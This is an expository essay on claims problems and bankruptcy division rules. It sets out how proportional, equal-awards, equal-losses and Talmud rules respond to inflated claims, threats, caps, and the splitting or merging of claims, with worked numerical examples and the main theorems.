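# Inflated claims when entitlements decide how something is divided, and how they compare with threats

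## What is a claims-based division, and why does it invite exaggeration?

A claims problem arises when several parties have claims on a resource that is too small to meet them all. The creditors of a bankrupt firm face one, as do heirs when the debts and bequests of the deceased exceed the estate. The same mathematics covers people who share the cost of a public project. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the remaining global carbon budget, with countries' projected emissions as the claims.

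The outcome of a claims-based division depends on the size of each party's claim, so a party that exaggerates may get more. A party can also try to enlarge its share by threatening to harm the others unless they concede. Both tactics shift value from one party to another without creating any. They differ in that an inflated claim changes what a party appears to deserve, while a threat changes what the others can expect if talks fail.

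People had rules for dividing an amount too small to satisfy every claim long before anyone studied the problem mathematically. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, traces the proportional rule to Aristotle and two rules of equal division to Maimonides, the twelfth-century jurist and philosopher. Thomson dates the formal study to a 1982 paper in which Barry O'Neill set out the model that economists still use.

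### The model and four rules

In the model, each party $i$ has a claim $c_i$ on an estate $E$, and the claims add up to a total $C$ that is larger than $E$. A division rule is a formula that takes the estate and the claims and returns an award $x_i$ for each party. Thomson requires that no award be negative or exceed the party's claim, and that the awards add up to exactly $E$.

In this model, the formula uses only a party's claim (what it says others owe it), which may differ from its entitlement (what they really owe it). This simplification is harmless when a court is looking at undisputed loans, but less so elsewhere. *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (Aumann and Maschler, 1985) points out the difference. In bankruptcy, all the claims are valid but there is too little money to pay them, whereas two people who grip the same garment and each insist on owning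 it cannot both be right. Claim inflation means stating a claim above one's entitlement, either by exaggerating a real one or by making one up.

Four rules come up again and again. The proportional rule pays every party the same fraction of its claim:

$$x_i = \frac{c_i}{C}\,E$$

Modern law often uses proportional division. Aumann and Maschler describe the rationale as treating each dollar of debt the same, whoever holds it.

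Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same amount $\alpha$, except that nobody receives more than its claim:

$$x_i = \min(c_i, \alpha), \quad \text{with } \alpha \text{ such that the awards add up to } E$$

It is as if all the parties drew from the estate at the same rate. A party stops once it has its full claim, and the rest continue.

Constrained equal losses applies the same idea to shortfalls. Everyone falls short of its claim by the same amount $\beta$, except that nobody receives less than zero:

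$$x_i = \max(0, c_i - \beta), \quad \text{with } \beta \text{ such that the awards add up to } E$$

This favours large claims, whereas constrained equal awards favours small ones.

The contested garment rule is for two parties. It comes from the Mishna, the early code of rabbinic law. Two people hold a garment, one claims all of it and the other claims half, and they receive three quarters and one quarter. The person who claims only half has conceded the other half, so they are really arguing about what remains, and they split that equally. In general, each party first receives what the other does not claim, and the two share the rest equally:

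$$x_i = \frac{E + \min(c_i, E) - \min(c_j, E)}{2}$$

With three or more parties, "the part the other does not claim" no longer has an obvious meaning. Aumann and Maschler therefore required that any two claimants split their combined award as the contested garment rule would split it. They proved that every claims problem has exactly one division with this property, and economists call the extended rule the Talmud rule. It explains a puzzling division in another passage of the Mishna, where creditors with claims of 100, 200 and 300 on an estate of 200 receive 50, 75 and 75. These awards are neither equal nor proportional to the claims, but they fit the Talmud rule. For example, the creditors claiming 100 and 200 receive 125 together. The one claiming 100 concedes 25 of that, the one claiming 200 concedes nothing, and an equal split of the remaining 100 leaves them with 50 and 75.

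### Forty, eighty, and a false hundred

Suppose a trader dies and leaves 100. He owed 40 to Ann and 80 to Ben, so the estate is 20 short.

If both tell the truth, the proportional rule pays five sixths of each claim, 33.3 to Ann and 66.7 to Ben. Under constrained equal awards an even split would be 50 each, but Ann may not receive more than her claim, so she gets 40 and Ben gets 60. Under constrained equal losses each of them loses 10, which leaves 30 and 70. The contested garment rule leads to the same figures by another road: Ann does not claim 60 of the 100, so Ben takes that; Ben does not claim 20, so Ann takes that; they halve the last 20. (The agreement is no accident. For two parties who each claim no more than the estate, both formulas reduce to $(E + c_i - c_j)/2$.)

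Now suppose Ann claims the whole 100 while Ben stays honest. The table shows the awards as Ann/Ben, and also the awards when Ben claims 100 and Ann is honest.

| Rule | Both truthful | Ann claims 100 | Ann's gain | Ben claims 100 | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33.3 / 66.7 | 55.6 / 44.4 | 22.2 | 28.6 / 71.4 | 4.8 |
| Constrained equal awards | 40 / 60 | 50 / 50 | 10 | 40 / 60 | 0 |
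| Constrained equal losses | 30 / 70 | 60 / 40 | 30 | 20 / 80 | 10 |
| Contested garment | 30 / 70 | 60 / 40 | 30 | 20 / 80 | 10 |

Under all four rules, Ann's lie brings her more than the 40 she lent. The condition that no award may exceed the claim doesn't prevent this, because it applies to her inflated claim. Everything she gains by lying comes out of Ben's award. Under constrained equal losses, his shortfall grows from 10 to 40, although he did nothing wrong and his claim never changed.

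Constrained equal awards is the rule in the table least open to a large exaggeration, but it can reward a small one the most. If Ann raises her claim only from 40 to 45, she gains 5 under constrained equal awards, about 2.7 under the proportional rule, and 2.5 under constrained equal losses or the contested garment rule. The gain from a small lie depends on the marginal gain, which is the extra award that one more unit of claim brings. Under constrained equal awards, Ann's marginal gain is 1 until her claim reaches 50 and zero after that. Under constrained equal losses and the contested garment rule, it stays at one half until her claim reaches 100. Under the proportional rule, it starts at about 0.56 and declines as her claim grows.

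The rules also differ once a claim exceeds the estate. Aumann and Maschler remark that debt beyond the whole estate might well be irrelevant, since nobody can receive more than there is. The contested garment rule ignores the excess, so Ann gets 60 whether she claims 100 or 1,000. Constrained equal losses counts it, so a claim of 180 would give Ann the entire estate. Under the proportional rule, her award approaches 100 as her claim grows but never reaches it.

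### Why a fair rule pays for larger claims

Claims monotonicity requires that a party's award not fall when its claim grows and everything else stays the same. All four rules satisfy it. In *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026) attribute the incentive to inflate claims to this property and see in it a built-in tension between fairness and incentives.

The requirement is hard to object to on grounds of fairness. If Ann had really lent 60, a rule that cut her award because of it would punish her for lending more and give her a reason to hide part of the loan. But the requirement compares only claims, since nothing else enters the formula. Ann's award at a claim of 60 is the same whether she lent 60 or lent 40 and invented the rest, so a rule that protects honest large creditors also protects small creditors who exaggerate.

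Monotonicity requires only that a larger claim never lower the award. But under any rule that pays out the whole estate and never pays anyone more than their claim, a larger claim must sometimes raise the award. For example, Ann and Ben are dividing an estate of 100. If Ann claims 0 and Ben claims 100, Ben must receive everything. If Ann would gain nothing by raising her claim to 100, then Ben still receives everything when both claim 100. By the same reasoning, if Ann claims 100 and Ben would gain nothing by raising his claim from 0 to 100, then Ann receives everything when both claim 100. They can't both receive everything, so at least one of them must gain by claiming more.

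A designer can still choose who has an incentive to exaggerate and how strong it is. Suppose a rule pays Ben in full before Ann gets anything. If Ben claims 80, Ann gets 20 however much more than that she claims, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. But Ben gains one unit for every unit he adds to his claim, up to 100. Courts try to reduce the incentive without changing the formula, by demanding evidence and punishing fraud, but honest claimants then bear the cost of proof too.

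### Disagreement points, threats and claims points

A settlement need not rest on claims. The branch of bargaining theory that John Nash founded in 1950 starts from what happens if the parties fail to settle. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) gives the standard definitions. A bargaining problem consists of a set of feasible outcomes, each listing what every party would get, and a disagreement point, which lists what they get if they cannot agree. Nash's solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If Ann and Ben are bargaining over 100, care only about the money, and would each end up with 30 if talks broke down, Nash's solution gives them 50 each. The loans of 40 and 80 do not affect this result, so lying about them would not change it.

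Threats act on the disagreement point. A threat is a declared intention to make the other party worse off unless it concedes, which the threatener would not otherwise carry out. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguishes threats from announcements that only report one's own incentives, such as a warning that one will fight if attacked. A union that calls a costly strike over a few cents an hour, or a driver who will ram any car that does not yield, would be acting against their own interest, both before the event and after it. Such a threat therefore needs commitment, which means the threatener has to remove the choice not to carry it out, or seem to.

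Suppose Ann can credibly commit to a spiteful lawsuit if Ben refuses her terms, and the suit would cost her 10 and Ben 30. The disagreement point moves from 30 each to 20 for Ann and 0 for Ben. Nash's solution then moves from an even split to 60 for Ann and 40 for Ben, so Ann gains 10 without actually suing. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his theory to situations in which threats can play a role.

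Schelling also distinguishes two kinds of fooling in bargaining. One is deception about facts, as when a buyer lies about his income. The other is purely tactical and can work even when each side knows everything about the other. Claim inflation is the first kind, so it fails once the other side knows the facts. A threat can be the second kind. Ben may know exactly what Ann's lawsuit would cost her and still give in if he believes she has bound herself to suing.

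Some bargaining solutions depend on claims as well as on what happens if the parties disagree. Chun and Thomson (1992), in *Bargaining problems with claims*, added a claims point to Nash's model. This point lists what each party claims, and it lies outside the feasible set because the parties cannot all have what they ask for. Lombardi and Yoshihara (2008), in *Alternative Characterizations of the Proportional Solution for Nonconvex Bargaining Problems with Claims*, restate the model and its main solution, which is the last feasible outcome on a straight line from the disagreement point to the claims point. Each party's gain over disagreement is then in proportion to the distance between its disagreement payoff and its claim. Chun and Thomson derived this solution from four requirements: no other feasible outcome is better for everyone, parties in identical positions receive the same, the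 units used to measure each party's payoff do not matter, and nobody loses when the feasible set grows while the disagreement and claims points stay the same. If Ann and Ben would both get nothing without a deal, the line from (0, 0) to (40, 80) meets the limit of 100 at 33.3 and 66.7, the proportional awards again. If Ann claims 100 instead of 40, she gets 55.6. The solution is therefore open to inflated claims, and threats can still affect it because the line starts at the disagreement point.

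### The ways to manipulate a claims-based division

Raising one's own claim is the most obvious manipulation, but there are at least five others, some of which don't overstate the total.

A party can sometimes gain by splitting its claim. Under constrained equal awards, Ben's claim of 80 earns him 60. If he presents it as claims of 40 by two different creditors, there are three equal claims, each receives 33.3, and Ben collects 66.7. Under rules that favour large claims, claimants can gain by merging their claims instead. Under constrained equal losses, if Ann claims 40 and two other creditors claim 40 each, those two receive 66.7 between them if they file separately and 70 if they file jointly. Neither tactic works under the proportional rule, because it pays the same fraction of every unit of claim however the parties bundle them.

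Allies can also gain by shifting claims among themselves, without changing their number or their total claim. Suppose two allied creditors hold Ben's 80 between them, one with 10 and the other with 70. Constrained equal awards pays them 10 and 50, or 60 together. If they reallocate the claims so that each holds 40, they receive 66.7 together. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues use a condition against this, "no advantageous reallocation", which they apply only to parties whose claims exceed a guaranteed minimum.

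A false claimant is an invented identity that files a claim for someone already in the division. If it carries part of a real claim, the effect is the same as splitting. It can also carry a fabricated claim, and then even the proportional rule offers no defence. If Ben adds a fictitious creditor with a claim of 40, he collects a total of 75 of the 100, instead of the 66.7 he would have received alone.

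The last manipulation requires no lie, because a party can acquire a real entitlement solely to be paid for it. Suppose Ann knows that the estate will soon be divided proportionally, and she does some unneeded work under an old contract that obliges the estate to pay her 20 for it. Her true entitlement is now 60, and her award rises from 33.3 to 42.9. She comes out ahead if the work cost her less than 9.5, even if it was useless to everyone. In the carbon case, a country could build coal plants before a settlement so that an honest projection of its emissions would be higher.

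Schelling describes a similar tactic, in which a buyer who values a house at 20,000 dollars wants to convince the seller that it is worth only 16,000 to him. He likes the house because it is near his business, so he could make this true by moving the business away. Schelling points out that the move would leave the buyer no better off than if he had paid the higher price. Likewise, buying an entitlement is worthwhile only when it costs less than the extra award. When it does, an audit will not help, because the auditor will find that the claim is true.

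## What happens if everyone may claim as much as they like?

Suppose nobody audits claims, stating one costs nothing, and each party always prefers more money to less. The outcome then depends mostly on whether anything limits the claims, and very little on the division rule.

### A rule that gives no reason to exaggerate

A rule that pays out the whole estate and never awards a party more than it claims must sometimes reward exaggeration, so a designer could try letting awards exceed claims. For two parties, the designer could require the rule to pay out the whole estate, give equal awards for equal claims, and keep a party's award the same when only its own claim changes.

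Only one rule does all this. Suppose Ann claims 40 and Ben 80, and the estate is 100. If Ann claimed 80 instead, the two claims would be equal and she would receive 50. Her own claim makes no difference to her award, so she must also receive 50 when she claims 40, and Ben receives the other 50. The same step works for any pair of claims:

$$x_1(c_1, c_2) = x_1(c_2, c_2) = \frac{E}{2}$$

The rule therefore gives everyone an equal share, whatever they claim. Because it ignores claims, nobody can manipulate it by exaggerating, but it also ignores how much each party really lent. Ann lent 40 and Ben lent 80, but each collects 50, so Ann gains 10 and Ben loses 30.

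Requiring only that a larger claim never raise the award would allow perverse rules, such as one that gives the entire estate to whoever claims less and splits it if the claims are equal. Ann and Ben would not exaggerate under that rule, but they would compete to claim the least. Claims monotonicity excludes such a rule.

Most rules in use do limit each award to the amount claimed, which raises the question of how small the reward for exaggeration can be. Ertemel (2026), in *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards*, answers this for a simple case. Every claimant can prove a claim to the same basic amount $L$. Some are also entitled to a fixed extra amount, but only the claimants themselves know whether they are. The estate is enough to pay all the basic amounts, but the remainder, $R$, is too little to pay everyone the extra.

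Suppose $m$ claimants ask for the extra and the estate can't pay them all in full. The others receive at most $L$ each, so the rest of the estate goes to these $m$. Under equal treatment, each of them gets at least $L + R/m$. A claimant with no right to the extra would have received at most $L$ by being honest, so lying gains them at least $R/m$.

For example, suppose four creditors can each prove 20 and might each be due another 20. The estate is 100, so $R$ is 20. If one creditor asks for the extra 20 and a second falsely does the same, the second gains at least 10. If three have already asked, the fourth gains at least 5 by falsely asking too. Under constrained equal awards, the gains equal these minimums, while under the proportional rule they are 13.3 and 10.7.

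### Escalation without a cap

Under the proportional rule with no limit on claims, there is no best lie. Write $C_{-i}$ for the total that everyone except party $i$ claims. As Zumer and colleagues calculate, party $i$'s marginal gain is

$$\frac{E \cdot C_{-i}}{C^2}$$

This shrinks as the party's own claim grows, but it never reaches zero as long as somebody else claims something. If Ann claims 1,000 against Ben's 80, she gets 92.6 of the 100. If Ben then raises his claim to 10,000, he gets 90.9, and Ann can raise hers again.

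A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can do better by changing only its own. Here there is none, because whatever the claims are, somebody would gain by raising theirs. (If Ann claimed everything and Ben claimed nothing, Ben would be the one to move.)

The same problem is worse under constrained equal losses. With two parties, only the difference between their claims matters, and a party whose claim is 100 larger than the other's gets the whole estate. The party with the smaller claim therefore always has a reason to raise it above the other's.

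The other two rules give Ann and Ben no reason to keep raising their claims. Under constrained equal awards, a claim of 50 guarantees Ann half of the estate whatever Ben claims, and a higher claim guarantees no more. Under the contested garment rule, any part of a claim above 100 is ignored, so Ann and Ben both claim at least 100. Each gets 50 under both rules.

### What a cap changes

A court can end the escalation by refusing any claim larger than the estate, as Zumer and colleagues assume in their model. Under the proportional rule, Ann and Ben then both claim 100 and receive 50 each. If Ann lowered her claim to 99, she would get only 49.7, and the same is true for Ben, so neither has a reason to claim less.

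The cap produces an equilibrium but does not make the claims truthful. Under constrained equal losses, the result is the same equal split, whereas honest claims would have given 30 and 70.

Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus (2012), in *A non-cooperative support for equal division in estate division problems*, showed that this holds for a wide range of rules. They assume that the rule is efficient, so it pays out the whole estate if the claims add up to at least that much and otherwise pays every claim in full. They also assume that it treats equal claims equally and never gives a party with a larger claim less than a party with a smaller one. Each party may claim any amount up to the same upper bound. Every pure equilibrium (one in which nobody chooses at random) then gives all parties the same amount. If the bound is the size of the estate, each party receives an equal share of the estate.

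The reason takes only a few steps. Let there be $n$ parties and a common cap $K$ that is at least $E/n$. Whatever the others claim, suppose Ann raises her claim to the cap:

1. Nobody now claims more than Ann, so nobody receives more than she does.
2. If the claims add up to at least $E$, the awards add up to exactly $E$. The largest of $n$ awards cannot be below their average, so Ann receives at least $E/n$.
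3. If the claims add up to less than $E$, the rule pays them all in full, and Ann receives $K$, which is also at least $E/n$.

Any party can therefore secure an equal share by claiming the cap. In equilibrium nobody gets less than that, because they would switch to claiming the cap. The $n$ shares cannot total more than the estate $E$, so each party gets exactly $E/n$. It is always an equilibrium for everyone to claim the cap, because anyone who claims less becomes the lowest claimant and cannot get more than an equal share.

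This argument doesn't depend on entitlements, and it depends on little about the rule beyond how it treats the largest claim. All four rules from the example of Ann and Ben meet the conditions, so they all lead to equal division if everyone may claim freely up to the same cap, and choosing between them on grounds of fairness is then pointless. Equal division also makes each person's share depend on the number of claimants. If Ben added one fictitious creditor, his share would rise from a half to two thirds.

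The result depends on these conditions. A rule that pays Ben before Ann violates equal treatment, and under it Ben would claim 100 and take everything. Ashlagi and colleagues also tried replacing order preservation with claims monotonicity. With two parties, the result still holds, because Ann can get half by matching Ben's claim, and claiming more can't hurt her. With more parties, matching a rival guarantees only the same award as that rival, which might be less than an equal share. The result still holds for three parties but can fail for four or more. Equal division returns if the rule is also "nonbossy", which means that nobody can change what others receive without changing their own award.

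Ashlagi and colleagues conclude that when people cannot test whether claims are legitimate, the conflict escalates as far as it can. This prediction applies to parties who feel no reluctance to lie and risk nothing by it. Zumer and colleagues note that the theorem does not cover claimants who must spend money to support their claims.

The prediction also depends on the cap being the same for everyone. Suppose the court instead lets each creditor claim up to twice the amount in the loan papers, even if this exceeds the estate. Ann then claims 80 and Ben claims 160, though under some rules they could claim less and receive the same awards. The table shows the awards (Ann/Ben) under these claims, under honest claims and under a common cap.

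| Rule | Both truthful | Common cap of 100 | Cap at twice the entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33.3 / 66.7 | 50 / 50 | 33.3 / 66.7 |
| Constrained equal awards | 40 / 60 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Constrained equal losses | 30 / 70 | 50 / 50 | 10 / 90 |
| Contested garment | 30 / 70 | 50 / 50 | 40 / 60 |

With individual caps, the choice of rule matters again. The proportional rule gives the same division as honest claims would, because it depends only on the ratio between claims, and doubling both doesn't change that ratio. Constrained equal losses does badly because doubling the claims also doubles the gap between them. A court that could set caps in exact proportion to entitlements would already know at least the ratios between those entitlements, but rough evidence about relative size may still be easier to get than proof of the exact amounts.

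### When the total is fixed and only its place is free

O'Neill's 1982 paper contains a game in which the parties can't exaggerate but still act strategically. As Thomson describes it, the estate consists of distinct parts, and each party stakes out a portion equal in size to its claim. Parties that stake the same part share it equally. They choose only where to place their claims, and they look for parts that few others want.

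Ann can stake 40 of the 100 and Ben 80, so they must overlap on at least 20. Ann does best to stake the 20 that Ben leaves free and 20 that he also claims. She gets the free 20 plus half of the shared 20, which makes 30, and Ben gets 70. These are the contested garment awards. *Non-Cooperative Solutions for Claims Problems* (Atlamaz, Berden and colleagues, 2008) confirms that two parties always end up with the contested garment awards in equilibrium if neither claims more than the estate.

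With more parties, the claims spread out as evenly as possible, so if some parts attract $K$ claims, all the others attract either $K$ or $K + 1$. The awards need not be unique. Atlamaz and colleagues give an example with an estate of 6 and claims of 1, 2 and 5. The claims add up to 8, so two units of the estate attract two claims each and the other four attract one each. The largest claimant overlaps with others on at most two units and therefore receives at least 4 in any equilibrium. The proportional rule would give that claimant only 3.75, so no equilibrium gives the proportional division.

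This changes if parties may stack several claims on the same part of the estate and share that part in proportion to their stacks. Atlamaz and colleagues show that the equilibrium awards approach proportional division as the layers get thinner. Ann's and Ben's awards would then move from 30 and 70 towards 33.3 and 66.7, even with the same claims and the same estate.

Peters, Schröder and Vermeulen (2013), in *Claim games for estate division problems*, asked whether it matters how the parties share a part that several of them have claimed. In their version too a party may stack claims, but only in whole layers, and no party's total may exceed the estate. They found that if the estate is larger than half the sum of the entitlements, every sharing rule meeting four basic conditions leads to the same equilibria and the same awards. The estate is then large enough that no part attracts more than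 two claims, and the rules can differ only on parts that do. Under all of them, a party alone on a part gets all of it, and two parties with one claim each split it equally. They found no such general result for smaller estates.

When the estate is this large, the Talmud rule always produces awards that are possible in equilibrium. So does the random arrival rule, which gives each claimant the average of what they would get over all possible orders of arrival if claimants were paid in full in turn until the money ran out. Ann and Ben would get 40 and 60 if Ann came first and 20 and 80 if Ben did, so the rule awards them 30 and 70.

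When everyone may claim freely up to the same cap, they all end up with the same amount whichever rule is used. The choice of rule can also make no difference in O'Neill's game, but there Ben keeps his advantage over Ann because he actually has more to stake. The game works only if somebody has established each person's total beforehand. Otherwise, Ann could invent 10 more to stake and receive another 5.

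### Parties who want only so much

Creditors would take any amount of money, but a farmer who needs 40 hours of irrigation may have no use for 50, and the extra water could even ruin the crop. Economists call the farmer's preferences single-peaked, meaning that a party has an ideal amount and is worse off the further its award falls below or rises above that amount. When parties have such preferences, a rule can use their claims and still give everyone a reason to be honest.

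Suppose Ann's field needs 40 hours of water and Ben's needs 80, and there are 100 hours to share. Constrained equal awards gives Ann 40 and Ben 60. Ann has what she wants and would only harm herself by asking for more. Ben wants more, but any claim of 60 or more gets him 60, and a smaller claim would get him less. Telling the truth is best for each of them, whatever the other claims.

Yves Sprumont proved in 1991 that only one rule, the uniform rule, has this property if the rule must also be efficient and must not depend on the parties' names. Ertemel points out that it coincides with constrained equal awards whenever there is too little to go round. When there is too much, the two differ because the uniform rule still hands out everything, while a division rule for claims stops once it has met them.

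Ertemel also explains why the result does not carry over to debts. If the 100 is money, Ann prefers 50 to 40 and can get 50 by claiming it. The same may happen with water if she can sell the surplus to a neighbour. Under constrained equal awards, claiming honestly is the best policy only when a party has no use for more than its true claim.

Under the other rules, people exaggerate even when their wants are limited. With honest reports, the proportional rule gives Ann 33.3 hours, so she claims 53.3 to get the 40 she wants. This leaves Ben with 60, and he raises his own claim in turn. Without a cap there is again no equilibrium, since Ann wants 40 percent of the water and Ben wants 80 percent, which cannot both be met. With a cap of 100, Ben claims 100 and Ann claims 66.7, which gives them 40 and 60. These are the same awards as under the uniform rule, but to reach them Ann and Ben must each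 work out what the other will claim. Anyone who used their claims to plan next year's water supply would also overestimate the demand.

### Why shops order more than they need

Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere applied this reasoning to supply chains in 1999. In their model, a supplier with limited capacity sells to several retailers, and only the retailer itself knows how much stock it needs. A retailer loses sales if it gets too little stock and has unsold goods if it gets too much. If the orders exceed capacity, the supplier rations the goods by a rule that the retailers know in advance.

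Under proportional rationing, a retailer that expects a shortage has a reason to order more than it needs, but it may hold back because it would have to take the whole order if the shortage never came. Suppose Ann's shop needs 40 units, the supplier has 100, and Ben is equally likely to order 80 or 20. Each missing unit costs Ann 3 in lost profit, and each surplus unit costs her 1. If she orders 40, she falls 6.7 short when Ben's order is large, for an average loss of 10. If she orders 53.3, she gets exactly 40 when Ben's order is large but has 13.3 too many when it is small, for an average loss of 6.7, so she inflates her order. If a surplus unit also cost 3, the inflated order would lose her 20 on average, and she would do better to order 40.

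The supplier suffers too, because it can no longer tell which shops need the goods most. Rationing by the uniform rule solves this, since each shop then does best to order what it needs. But Cachon and Lariviere also found that if a rule leads shops to order truthfully, it does not maximise their total profit. The uniform rule, for instance, gives the same amount to every shop whose order is not filled in full, even if one of them would earn far more from the next unit than the others would.

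### Reporting a different attitude to risk

Nash's bargaining solution involves no claims, but it does depend on how much each party values each possible amount, and a party can misreport that as well. Suppose Ann and Ben divide 100 and get nothing if they disagree. Ann reports that an amount $x$ is worth $x^a$ to her, and Ben reports $x^b$, with both exponents between 0 and 1. A lower exponent means that extra money matters less to a party that already has some, which makes it more cautious about risking a deal. Nash's solution maximises $x^a(100 - x)^b$ and gives Ann

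$$x = \frac{a}{a + b} \cdot 100$$

This is the proportional rule with $a$ and $b$ in place of the claims. If Ann's true exponent is one half and Ben's is 1, she gets 33.3 when both report honestly. If she claims to be indifferent to risk, as Ben is, she gets 50. The theory doesn't allow exponents above 1 here, because they would describe a party that likes risk, so both parties face a cap of 1 and report it. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that the same thing happens with a much wider range of utility functions when there is a single good to divide. Both parties do best to report that they are indifferent to risk, and they split the good equally. With several goods, true tastes still have some influence. Joel Sobel found in 1981 that the possible equilibria then include the divisions a market would produce if both parties had the same budget, so Ann and Ben can end up with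 quite different goods.

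## Which rules resist splitting, merging and invented claimants?

When everyone may claim freely up to a common cap, all claimants receive the same amount, so what a party collects depends on how many claimants it puts forward. The number of claimants can matter even when every claim is honest, because parties can still combine or split their claims. De Frutos notes in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (1999) that a married couple can file as a single creditor, the partners of a firm can file separately, and a bank can move part of its claim to its subsidiaries.

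### Three conditions

A rule is splitting-proof if no party can gain by replacing its claim with several smaller ones that add up to the same amount. If party $i$ receives $x_i$ for the whole claim and the pieces would receive $y_1, \dots, y_k$, the condition is

$$y_1 + \dots + y_k \le x_i$$

A rule is merging-proof if no group can gain by combining its claims into one. If the members of a group $S$ receive $x_i$ each when they file separately, and $y$ in total when they file jointly, then

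$$y \le \sum_{i \in S} x_i$$

Reallocation-proofness concerns groups that keep the same number of claimants but shift amounts between them. Suppose the members of $S$ change their individual claims without changing the total, and their awards move from $x_i$ to $x_i'$. The condition is

$$\sum_{i \in S} x_i' = \sum_{i \in S} x_i$$

This is an equality because any such shift can be reversed. If a group lost by moving from one arrangement to another, a group starting from the second would gain by moving to the first.

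Shifting claims between creditors takes some cooperation, as an example in Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai's *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (2005) shows. Three creditors claim 1, 3 and 3 on an estate of 6, and under constrained equal awards they receive 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor transfers one unit of its claim to the first, everyone receives 2. The first two then have 4 between them instead of 3.5, but the second has lost half a unit. It will agree to the transfer only if the first compensates it, though no agreement is needed when both accounts have the same owner.

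### Why only the proportional rule resists both splitting and merging

O'Neill proved the first theorem on the subject in a 1982 paper, showing that only the proportional rule resists both splitting and merging and also meets a few basic requirements. The paper had circulated earlier as the discussion paper *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (1980).

A rule that resists splitting and merging must be additive, meaning that the award for two claims together equals the sum of the awards for each. Let $E$ be the estate and $C$ the total claims, and suppose the rule pays out the whole estate and never gives a negative award.

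1. Splitting and merging undo each other. If neither ever raises a joint award, neither can lower it.
2. Suppose everyone except Ben merges. Their joint award stays the same, and therefore so does Ben's. How the others hold their claims makes no difference to him. He could also pass his whole claim to a new claimant, so names make no difference either. For a given estate and total, the award depends only on the size of the claim, and we can write it as $f(c)$.
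3. Merging a claim of $x$ with a claim of $y$ leaves the joint award unchanged, so $f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)$.
4. A party that held all the claims would receive the whole estate. If $t$ parties hold equal parts of $C$, each receives $E/t$, and a party holding $s$ of those parts receives $sE/t$.
5. Since awards are never negative, $f(x + y)$ is at least $f(x)$, so a larger claim never gets less. Any claim that is not an exact fraction of $C$ lies between fractions just below and just above it, and its award must lie between theirs. This leaves only

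$$f(c) = \frac{c}{C}\,E$$

Ann's claim of 40 is a third of the 120 claimed in total, and Ben's claim of 80 is the rest. Three claims of 40 would receive 33.3 each, so Ben must get 66.7. If a rule paid him less, he would gain by splitting his claim into two 40s. If it paid him more, two creditors with claims of 40 each would gain by merging them.

O'Neill also assumed that claimants' names do not affect their awards, that awards do not jump everywhere as claims change, and that adding a claimant with a claim of zero affects nobody. Youngsub Chun showed in 1988 that the last assumption was unnecessary, and de Frutos then removed the other two. For example, a rule that depends on names might give the whole estate to whoever stands first on a list. The third creditor would then receive nothing, but could take everything by moving half its claim to an invented creditor who stands first.

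Later theorems assume even less. Ju and colleagues found that the proportional rule is singled out just by ruling out gains from splitting one claim in two or merging two claims into one. They also replaced the ban on negative awards with a weaker condition, which excludes only rules whose awards vary without limit in both directions. Calleja and Llerena (2022), in *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, consider only merging and splitting by identical claimants. The proportional rule is still the only one that resists both if claims are positive rational numbers, and adding either claims monotonicity or continuity extends the result to all claims. A designer therefore has no more rules to choose from after assuming that large conspiracies are unlikely, or that parties would only split their claims evenly.

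The theorem also applies to probability. When new evidence rules out some possibilities, the rest must share a total probability of 1. If that total is the "estate" and the probabilities someone had given the remaining possibilities are the "claims", then the proportional rule is Bayes' rule. The chance of rain should not depend on whether a forecaster lists rain as one possibility or as light rain and heavy rain.

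Ju and colleagues also consider debts of different kinds, such as bonds that the law ranks ahead of shares. The only suitable rule for these debts pays each class in full, in order of rank, until the money runs short, and then divides what is left proportionally within the next class. With an estate of 100, bond claims of 60 and share claims of 120, bondholders receive their full 60 and shareholders receive 40, a third of what they claim. Claimants gain nothing by moving claims between accounts, but a shareholder who passes off a share as a bond still gains, because that changes the totals of the two classes.

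Ju and colleagues note that no rule meets the conditions if awards must be whole units, as with seats or rooms. *On proportionality in multi-issue problems with crossed claims* (Acosta-Vega, Algaba and Sánchez-Soriano, 2022) adapts the proportional rule to several resources, where each party makes a single claim that applies to every resource it needs. The adapted rule resists splitting, and it resists merging by parties that need the same resources.

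### Which manipulation the other rules reward

Under constrained equal awards, Ben raises his award from 60 to 66.7 by splitting his claim of 80 in two. If he splits it into four claims of 20, he recovers the full 80 and Ann gets only 20. Merging claims can reduce what claimants receive. If three creditors claim 40, 40 and 80, the two smaller ones receive a total of 66.7 if they claim separately, but only 50 if they merge.

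Constrained equal losses instead favors merging over splitting. With claims of 40, 40 and 80, each creditor loses 20, so the two smaller ones receive 40 between them. If they merge into a single claim of 80, their joint award rises to 50. But when Ben faces only Ann and splits his 80 into two 40s, his award falls from 70 to 66.7. Under the proportional rule, the two small creditors get 50 whether or not they merge, and Ben gets 66.7 whether or not he splits.

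Constrained equal awards fills each claim up to the same limit, so a claimant can gain by splitting a large claim into several smaller ones. Under constrained equal losses, each claimant gives up the same amount before receiving anything, so two claimants can gain by merging because they give up that amount only once.

De Frutos generalises this to rules that can be written as

$$x_i = h(\lambda, c_i)$$

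where $\lambda$ is the same for everyone and adjusts until the awards add up to the estate. For constrained equal awards, $h$ is the smaller of $\lambda$ and the claim. H. Peyton Young had shown that this family contains exactly the rules that are continuous, symmetric and consistent. Consistency means that if some parties leave with their awards and the others divide the remainder by the same rule, nobody's award changes. Within this family, a rule is merging-proof if and only if $h$ is concave in the claim, so that for a fixed $\lambda$ each further unit of claim brings no more than the one before. It is splitting-proof if and only if $h$ is convex, so that each further unit brings no less. Only a straight line is both. Ju (2003), in *Manipulation via merging and splitting in claims problems*, gives similar characterisations for manipulation by pairs.

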